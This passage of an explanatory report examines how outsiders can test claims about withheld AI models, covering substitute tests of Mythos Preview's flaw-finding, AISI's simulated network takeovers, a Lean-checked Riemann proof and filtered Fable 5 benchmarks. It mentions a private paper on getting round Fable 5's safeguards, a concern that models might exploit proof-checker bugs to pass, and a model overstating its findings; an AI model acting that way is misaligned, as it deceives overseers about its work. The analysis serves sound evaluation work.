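| Fort | One function, with hints | Found by all 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep, whole file | One file | At best partly explained, in 2 of 8 runs (GPT-5.4) | At best partly explained, in 1 of 8 runs (Qwen 3.6-plus) |
| Semgrep, one function | One function | Partly explained in all 8 runs (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4) | Opus 4.6 fully explained it in 1 of 8 runs |
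| Vidoc Security | One file, split up by the model | Found in 3 of 3 runs by both models | Found in 3 of 3 runs by Opus 4.6, in none by GPT-5.4 |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs. Most of the difference probably came from how the testers used the model. This partly supports Fort. It also means that a failed attempt with a public model is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because another team may succeed with the same model.

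All three companies drew conclusions that suit their products. Semgrep recommended pairing language models with conventional filtering software, and Vidoc told readers when "VIDOC becomes necessary". But their interests matter less than a developer's would, because anyone who doubts their findings can buy access to the same models and test them on the same code.

### From one function to a working attack

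Someone searching for an unknown flaw does not know which function to isolate, and Fort notes that a large codebase often has hundreds of thousands of files. Vidoc's models chose which sections of the file to examine, but Vidoc chose the file, knowing that it contained a flaw. Scanning a file cost less than $30, so scanning 100,000 files could cost up to $3 million, although a sensible searcher would start with the files most exposed to attack, as Anthropic did.

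False alarms become a bigger problem as the search widens. Suppose a codebase has 100,000 functions, ten of which contain serious flaws, and a model finds all ten but also wrongly flags one in twenty of the others. Someone would have to check about 5,000 false reports to find the ten real ones. In Fort's rerun, the six models were wrong about the repaired function in 12 of 18 runs. That function was unusually hard because it closely resembled the flawed version, so the models might do better on ordinary code. But tests on a function chosen for its flaw don't measure their error rate on ordinary code.

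After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to turn it into an attack that works reliably on a real machine despite its protections. AISLE asked its models how to do this for FreeBSD. None produced Mythos Preview's solution to the main obstacle. Several gave alternatives that looked plausible, but AISLE did not build them, and Vidoc did not attempt a working attack either.

Anthropic's case for withholding the model relied heavily on working attacks, such as the 181 against Firefox. The substitute tests weaken the claim that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, but have little bearing on the claim that it was unusually good at exploiting them. Skill at exploiting flaws also helps in finding them, because a working attack is the best proof that a flaw is real, and a model that can build one can discard many of its own false alarms.

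### What testers with access found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

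The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. It had no defenders and none of the usual defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

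Ten attempts are also very few. By a standard calculation, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Two equally able models with nine successes between them would still show a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. A second simulation, involving industrial equipment, provides stronger evidence of a difference. The newer Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

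Even an official test with the developer's cooperation may evaluate a different model from the one the developer is withholding. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that AISI and others had first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Some people who said that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview were comparing it with the early version.

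Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds attacks. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 scored two or three months ahead. Epoch therefore concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building attacks.

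The evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may have caused the rise, but Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and the same organisations might have found many of the flaws by spending as much on older models. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it had found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs, though, so there may have been little left to find.

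Companies with access to the model reported both strengths and limits. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security firm XBOW found the model extremely good at reading source code but less good at confirming that an attack works. XBOW also said that the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. Security companies generally got the best results when experienced researchers guided such models and checked their findings.

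Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. The curl result and some partners' reports suggest that false alarms were fairly rare, but they don't replace an overall false-alarm rate, which Anthropic could have published without revealing any flaws.

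### Checking the government's evidence

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was harder for outsiders to assess, because the government had not published its reasons and Fable 5 was no longer available to test. The remaining evidence was a private paper by Amazon researchers that described ways around Fable 5's safeguards and had apparently alarmed officials.

Anthropic had shown the paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. She concluded that the paper's findings should never have led to an export control, and that any attempt to remove the behaviour the paper described would make the model worse at defensive work.

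Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by 14 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that the ability in question was also available from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's other models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed without reading the paper, so the number of signatories shows how widely the profession objected to the order but is weak evidence about what the paper contained.

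Stamos later reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and, according to the Los Angeles Times, found no risks beyond those of other public models. He and Moussouris had each seen at least some of the evidence, and they reached similar conclusions. Neither was entirely detached, since Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as a reader and Stamos works for an AI security company. But Moussouris also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Nobody else could check their reading because the paper remained private.

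Their objections were also stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, which the same order covered. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was exploitable, but that only the Mythos models could then build a complete attack without human help. That distinction supports Anthropic's April claim about Mythos Preview, and his comparison with public models is not evidence against the claim because it was about Fable 5.

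### A toxin that turned out to be treatable

An earlier dispute, over a botulinum toxin, had a clearer outcome because independent scientists eventually tested the toxin itself. In 2013 Barash and Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, reported that bacteria from an infant with botulism produced what seemed to be a new type of the toxin, which they called type H. In their tests on mice, none of the antitoxins against the seven known types neutralised it. Because botulinum toxin is extremely poisonous and someone who knew the gene sequence might be able to make it, Barash and Arnon published their findings but withheld the sequence until an effective treatment existed.

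In 2015 Maslanka and colleagues, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other laboratories, reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F. Existing type A antitoxin neutralised it completely in mice and in nerve cells. Doctors were already using such antitoxins to treat botulism.

The later result refuted the California team's claim that no treatment worked, which was the main reason for secrecy, although the toxin was still poisonous. One experiment could settle that claim, but it required the toxin itself. Tests on other botulinum toxins could have shown that antitoxins usually work, but nobody disputed that. Withholding the sequence may still have been the right decision in 2013, given what the team had found.

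Anthropic's claim that its model is too dangerous to release can't be tested as a whole in the way the antitoxin claim could, because defence against hacking is not a single treatment. It depends on many separate measures, including how fast thousands of organisations install software fixes. But parts of the claim could be made just as specific. A developer could state, for example, that its model defeats a named set of defences in a given share of attempts, and then let someone else run the test.

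### Other reasons a developer might have

Sceptics of a danger claim often say the company is withholding the model for another reason, usually publicity, a shortage of computing power or protection from competitors. Several reasons can apply at once, so a company that enjoys the publicity may also have a dangerous model.

The evidence that developers withhold models for publicity is mostly that the announcements received a lot of attention. If publicity were the only reason, outside testers should find the models less capable than claimed. GPT-2's announcement does look overdone in hindsight. Mythos Preview held up better. AISI found a real advance, and Epoch looked for exaggeration and concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype". Schneier and Lie, who criticized Anthropic for publishing so little, still called its decision to withhold the model "evidence of seriousness".

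There is more specific evidence for a shortage of computing power. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a *Financial Times* report in which several unnamed people with knowledge of the matter said Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough capacity to serve customers. This is plausible because large models are expensive to run. It would also explain why Anthropic could offer a model of the same class to everyone nine weeks later.

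But a shortage of computing power does not easily explain why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public in June and kept Mythos 5 for selected partners, since the two shared an underlying model and presumably cost about the same to run. Concern about misuse explains it better. Anthropic may still have been short of both computing power and adequate safeguards in April, in which case it told the public only one of its reasons.

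Competition is the explanation with the weakest support. A developer may want to stop rivals from studying its best model or training their own on its answers, and limiting access to a short list of users helps with both. But the list for Mythos Preview included Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and Microsoft and Amazon build their own AI models. Competition may also encourage companies to claim that their models are dangerous, because each wants to appear as advanced as the others. Schneier and Lie wrote that OpenAI announced its own restricted hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, "not to be outdone". That is their interpretation, and the timing alone does not establish it.

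Evidence about a developer's motive for withholding a model mainly helps outsiders decide how much to rely on the developer's word when they have no better evidence. Even good evidence about motive would not settle whether the model is dangerous.

### How long before others have the same ability

Substitute tests can give outsiders an idea of how long withholding will make a difference. The most important comparison is with open-weight models, because their users can remove the safeguards and no company can switch the models off. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that these models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate describes general ability, and the gap may be wider for building attacks, where Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "within months".

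A delay of some months can still be useful if maintainers repair flaws in the meantime, as Anthropic intended, though repairs have been slow. Whether the delay was worth its drawbacks depends on what attackers would have done with the model during those months, which nobody can establish by comparing it with another model.

AISLE's result does not support the conclusion that Mythos Preview posed little danger. If cheap public models can do the same work, then attackers already have the ability, and withholding one more model achieves little. That would be a good argument against the restriction, but it would also mean that software users were in more danger than Anthropic had suggested.

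To judge the danger, testers would need to know how such models perform against defended networks. AISI plans simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, and intends to track the results of AI-assisted searches for flaws in real systems. If a model is withheld, only testers the developer gives access to will be able to run these simulations on it.

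## Can a discovery be trusted when the model behind it is withheld?

Outsiders can check some of what a withheld model has already done by examining its outputs, and mathematical proofs suit this especially well. To test what the model could do, they need the model itself or something close to it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He had used an internal version of the model, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It states that every zero, apart from the negative even integers, is a complex number with real part 1/2.

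AFP reported in *Claimed proof of Riemann Hypothesis could qualify for $1 million prize* that Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before. Alpöge acknowledged that people might read the timing cynically. Mathematicians didn't have to take his word for the proof, so the company's financial interest matters much less than it otherwise would.

### Rebuilding and checking the proof

Alpöge released his argument in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that software can check each step. A small program called the kernel applies fixed logical rules and rejects any step that does not follow. Authors can build on Mathlib, a public library of definitions and theorems already written in Lean. Alpöge's code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news report.

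A proof can pass Lean's checks and still not prove what its author says it does. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask about any such proof. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people care about? Does the code compile, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors? Does it prove that exact statement? And is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?

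Buzzard illustrated the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube, and the same is true of every higher power. Buzzard's version looked right, but it was false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and zero cubed plus zero cubed is zero cubed. Lean still accepted it as a well-formed statement, because checking whether a statement makes sense is separate from checking a proof of it.

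*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so the work that the first question requires had already been done. The statement takes a couple of lines: if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Because it predates the proof, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to suit the proof.

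Other theorems are harder to state. Buzzard describes the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in which the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. People can therefore be unsure what such a proof has proved, even after a machine has verified it completely.

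Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof on the day of its release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proving, and they are only Lean's three standard ones. If an author had assumed the hypothesis itself or left a step unfinished, the list would have included another axiom. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files he used were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered their definitions.

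To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file containing Mathlib's statement and nothing from Alpöge's code. Two independent programs then compared this statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved, and found them the same.

The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls that people found very few serious bugs in it for many years. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and some people began to worry that a model asked for a difficult proof would look for a bug in the checker instead. Breitner had seen no model attempt this unless somebody had told it to, but he still thought the danger worth removing. He wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

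Con-leche accepted the whole Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Nanoda, an older checker written in a different programming language, took about 28 minutes. Both worked from an inert data file exported from the finished proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the result.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Two organisations behind the software, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the statement. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis, while Sutherland's comparison also covers four other theorems, one of which extends the hypothesis to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

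Lean's developers want people to trust Lean, so third-party checkers provide stronger evidence than another endorsement from inside the project. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped check an Anthropic employee's proof. That would be a serious weakness if his log were the only evidence, but he published the files, commands and failed runs, and others obtained the same export without him.

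The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана*, a Russian news report, said Sutherland's own check with that kernel was still running on 22 November. Someone else may have completed the check first. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since the same kernel had already accepted every file separately.

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took much longer to check. Xataka's Spanish article *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on it and then said they were 99% certain. It took Hales from January 2003 until August 2014 to produce a version that a computer could check. Outsiders could check Alpöge's proof in a day because he had first published it in that form.

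On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, also became public. He said it was unfinished and had problems. No model was being withheld in his case, and mathematicians could question him directly, but they had much less reason to believe his proof than Alpöge's. For establishing that a theorem is true, the form of the published proof mattered more than access to whatever had produced it.

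### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians usually become convinced by a proof as they come to understand it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of the profession's values, says that proofs provide understanding as well as certainty. Alpöge's proof gave mathematicians certainty before they understood it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in AP's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that he did not understand the proof yet, but that anything that satisfied an "extraordinarily picky" computer would very probably satisfy him too. James Maynard of Oxford was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it had come from AI.

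This gap can close even while Anthropic withholds the model, because the code contains the complete argument and anyone may study it. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team had cut the proof to some 76,000 lines by the end of November, which would mean more than 99% of the original was unnecessary. This needs confirming, because it comes from a single newspaper report that doesn't name the team, but a proof of that length would be far more useful to a human reader.

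Alpöge has said he intends to write the argument up properly, but as of December no journal had published a full account for human readers. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the hypothesis and requires publication and two years of scrutiny before awarding it. The institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

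### How the proof came about

The checks do not verify Claude's role in the discovery, which is a large part of the announcement. A Lean file looks the same whether a model wrote it unaided or a mathematician dictated every idea. It also does not record which version of Claude was involved, what Alpöge typed, how many approaches failed or how much the computing cost.

Alpöge described in his own note how he and Claude divided the work. He started from the method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. By his account, he came up with a replacement that links mathematical transformations in a chain, and Claude determined the length it needed. He wrote that Claude "far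 outpaced me" near the end. According to the note, work began in earnest on 6 October, the breakthrough came on 15 November, and the more general theorem followed a day later.

This account is quite detailed and modest. Alpöge warned in a footnote that his description of Claude's part, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". But an honest participant can misjudge his own share of a collaboration, particularly when he does not fully understand the other share. He also works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. The company declined to comment or to make him available for an interview for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

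The length of the proof is a small example of the trouble with such details. News reports repeated that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that number, and it is unclear how literally to take the figure. The 17 million lines raised no similar problem, because anyone could download and count them.

Developers and authors can disclose more than this. In August 2026 Anthropic published a paper about the zeta function that names Claude as its author (Claude 2026). According to a note on its first page, Claude produced the argument, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two mathematicians are responsible for communicating the result. An appendix describes the discovery. Outsiders could check the theorem, but the paper came from an unreleased version of Claude, so they again had to take the description of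 the discovery on trust.

In November, *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) went further by naming the models used, which were Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code, while the author chose the questions, selected among the results and edited the main text. Naming the models matters because other researchers can obtain them, give them the same questions and see whether they produce anything similar. Success wouldn't prove that the author's account was accurate, but repeated failure would raise doubts about it.

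This history matters a good deal to anyone who wants to draw conclusions about AI from the proof, though it isn't needed to establish whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who compared the result to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind it to work for anything that can be tested, including improving AI itself. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers that possible, but suggests that the ability may instead not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

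Both readings depend on what Claude contributed. The proof could have come from a model that can settle a famous problem once a gifted specialist has picked the approach, which is impressive, or from one that can also pick the approach itself.

### Why successes do not give a success rate

A verified proof shows that a model, with whatever help it had, succeeded at least once, but even a collection of correct results cannot show how often it succeeds.

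Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test contains 68 problems. AI solved two of them (about 3%) on a fixed budget and a reported five (about 7%) across all attempts. Even if all five solutions are correct, someone who saw only those solutions could not work out either success rate, or tell this record apart from that of a system that tried five problems and solved them all.

More attempts also make an unreliable system look better. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A developer with enough computing power could therefore expect to find a correct proof, then publish it and discard the failures. Publishing the proof alone would not be dishonest. Mathematicians also discard their failed attempts, and those failures don't make the theorem less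 true.

The public knows of at least one earlier failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. The August paper began with a request to Claude about the hypothesis itself. Anthropic said at the time that Claude could not resolve it and had produced the smaller result as an unintended by-product. If the attempt had produced nothing worth publishing, outsiders might never have heard of it.

The missing success rate matters more for some purposes than others. A company deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how often it fails and what each success costs. A mathematician who can check every candidate proof in Lean may not mind a 1% success rate, as long as the attempts are cheap. The same goes for an attacker, who can test a suspected software flaw and discard it if it fails. A low success rate is therefore less reassuring about a dangerous ability when failed outputs are easy to recognise.

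To measure how often a model succeeds, someone has to fix the list of problems and the budget in advance, run the model on every problem and count the failures. This requires access to the model. A developer can report the success rate of a model it withholds, but outsiders can check only the successes.

### OpenAI's proofs

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's result covers a fluid acted on by an outside force. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post published the next day, reported that OpenAI had written out its results fully in Lean.

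Even so, AFP reported on 20 November that mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but still had not fully vetted it. AFP did not explain what remained to be done, but the Lean code evidently did not settle the matter by itself. Somebody still has to ask Buzzard's questions, beginning with whether the formal statement matches the problem the Clay Institute set.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger claim on the day of the Riemann announcement, that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. People can read their 79-page paper, but the proof depends on a numerical certificate, a file of computed results. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the two had stated in their repository that they had yet to release this file. Outsiders could not finish checking the proof until they did, and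 access to Claude would not have been a substitute for the file.

The September announcement also led to a dispute that checking the proof cannot resolve. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted related work on fluids on the same day as OpenAI, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", and OpenAI denied wrongdoing. The evidence for either account would be in messages and people's recollections.

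In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Buzzard estimated that about 45% came with some Lean code. Readers had to check the rest by reading the arguments, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal version could contain errors (The Next Web, October 2026). By 12 November OpenAI had retracted three of these roughly 400 manuscripts because of a sign error. That is a low rate, but it includes only errors found within five weeks.

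Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper rather than the conjecture, though Buzzard considered that an impressive achievement in its own right. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. It had published the code alongside the papers, apparently before all the formal versions were complete.

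Buzzard stressed that nobody had yet worked through all four questions for many of the manuscripts, and that he had no reason to expect them to fail. These results are unchecked, but that alone is no reason to doubt them.

Outsiders have since begun to do the missing work, and *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several of their Lean proofs. Joris Roos formalised one of OpenAI's estimates in analysis from a plan based on the company's argument. Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended a bound on the speed of matrix multiplication from the complex numbers to every field (a general kind of number system). None of them needed the model that wrote the original arguments. In mathematics, then, outsiders can check a withheld model's results and build on them, provided that the developer publishes the full argument.

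### An enzyme and its discoverers

Laboratory discoveries cannot be checked as quickly. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times (September 2026) then reported that a research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

The first of two claims to check is that the enzyme system exists and behaves as described. Another laboratory can test this without Claude if it has the right materials and methods, and enough time and money. If the experiment fails, the original finding may be wrong or the second laboratory may have done something differently, and there is no equivalent of the Lean kernel for determining which.

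The other claim is about how much of the discovery was Claude's. "Helped" could mean a large contribution or a small one, so Anthropic's announcement and the Copenhagen group's complaint could both be accurate. To judge the contribution, an outsider would want to see what the group told Claude, what Claude added, and when. Releasing the model would not settle this either, because a good answer about the enzymes now would not show what Claude had worked out for itself in the original conversations.

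The same uncertainty applies to Alpöge's proof, though he and Anthropic have no rival claimant. When a company presents a discovery as evidence of its model's ability, outsiders may be able to confirm the discovery but still have little idea how much ability it took.

### From machine-checked proof to laboratory finding

The results can be put in rough order by how far an outsider can confirm them without the model.

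| Kind of result | Example | What an outsider needs | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof of a statement that experts had already vetted | Riemann hypothesis | The code and a large computer | A flaw that every checker missed |
| Machine-checked proof of a statement with long new definitions | Classification of finite simple groups | The same, plus experts to read the definitions | Whether it is the intended theorem |
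| Proof that depends on an unpublished file | Navier–Stokes without an outside force | The missing file | Whatever the file was meant to establish |
| Written proof with Lean code for only part of it | Lech's multiplicity conjecture | Specialists to read the rest | Errors in the unformalised steps |
| Written proof without Lean code | More than half of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Specialists to read all of it | Errors anywhere, such as a wrong sign |
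| Laboratory finding | Anthropic's enzyme system | A laboratory, materials and time | Whether the effect appears again |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof belongs in the first or second row, depending on how easily experts can confirm its statement. A result can also move up the table. Alpöge and Buckmaster can release their certificate, and anyone with the skill can write the missing Lean code for one of OpenAI's manuscripts. Needing a large computer is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier Lean proof of 13 million lines, his machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 500 gigabytes. For the Riemann proof, Sutherland's exported file and con-leche reduced the requirement to about 50 gigabytes, which many university departments already have.

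## Can findings about a withheld model be reproduced?

A mathematician can check a proof without the model that wrote it. A claim about the model itself, such as how often it misses a tumour or refuses to help a hacker, is harder to check because repeating the measurement requires running the same model. Two of the best-known disputes over such claims concerned scientific tools developed by Google.

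### Breast-cancer screening and AlphaFold 3

In January 2020, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues at Google and several partner institutions published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* in *Nature*. They reported that their model read screening mammograms more accurately than the radiologists who had originally examined them. In the American data, the model's rate of false alarms was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 points lower. The team did not release the code, saying that it depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and that their written methods were detailed enough for others to rebuild the system.

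Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected that October in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, also in *Nature*. They listed training settings the Google paper had left out and argued that without working code the study lost much of its scientific value. The Google team replied with further details of the method but still did not release the model, partly out of concern that people could misuse medical software released without a regulator's oversight, which might put patients at risk.

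The extra details helped anyone who wanted to train a similar model, but a similar model has its own error rate. The published error rates came from testing one set of weights on one set of images, and Google's licence for the American images did not allow it to publish them. Google could instead have released a file listing the model's score for each image and the patient's diagnosis. Readers could then have recalculated the error rates, though they would still have had to trust that the scores came from the model.

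The second dispute ended sooner. In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper by Abramson, Adler and colleagues on AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules they bind to. The paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer cannot run. Scientists could use the model through a website, but it limited the number of predictions a day and offered only a short list of small molecules, so someone designing a new drug could not test the model on that drug.

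Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter of protest, and one of the paper's reviewers said he had asked for the code without success. *Nature* normally expects authors to share code. Its editors defended the exception partly by saying they consider biosecurity in such decisions. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so in November. It also gave the weights to academics who applied for them.

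Other teams had already built their own versions from the pseudocode. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, and the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Chai reported a 77% success rate on a standard test of how small molecules fit into proteins, compared with the 76% DeepMind reported for AlphaFold 3.

These rebuilds were good evidence that the method worked, and they gave scientists something to use in the meantime. They could not confirm DeepMind's 76% figure, which academics could check on the original model only after November. AlphaFold 3 had learned mainly from a public archive of protein structures, so the rebuilders could use most of the same training data, which is rarely possible with language models.

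### Testing Claude Fable 5

Anyone could buy access to Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026, but testers could not fully measure it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, attributes this to automatic filters that screened every prompt for questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models, and kept those prompts from reaching Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead. Claude Code, the coding app that some testers used, recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers who used the API got a refusal and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

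The way refusals are scored could change a result greatly. Vals AI, a testing company, published one set of results with Opus 4.8 filling in for Fable 5 on refused questions and another with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% under the first method and 94th with 55.56% under the second, so Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38 of every 100 questions. Neither score measures Fable 5's own accuracy on science questions, because the first includes another model's answers and the second penalises Fable 5 for questions it never received. On Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks, the two methods differed by only 0.22 points.

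Testers could also count only the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long computer tasks, it passed 22.8% of these, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This measures Fable 5 itself but leaves out the tasks that the filters caught, and Agents' Last Exam reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, did not publish a verified score. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation would not share its private test questions on those terms. Its caution is understandable, because a secret test loses its value if the questions end up in a developer's training data.

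Fable 5 could be measured directly on most kinds of work, although The Batch's article concludes that Anthropic's safeguards made this impossible. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its main index, Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on only about 8% of the tasks. But Vals AI met refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, the subjects where Anthropic considered the model dangerous. Anthropic can also adjust the filters at any time, so a tester who repeats a test a month later may get a different score from the same underlying model.

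### Models that change or disappear

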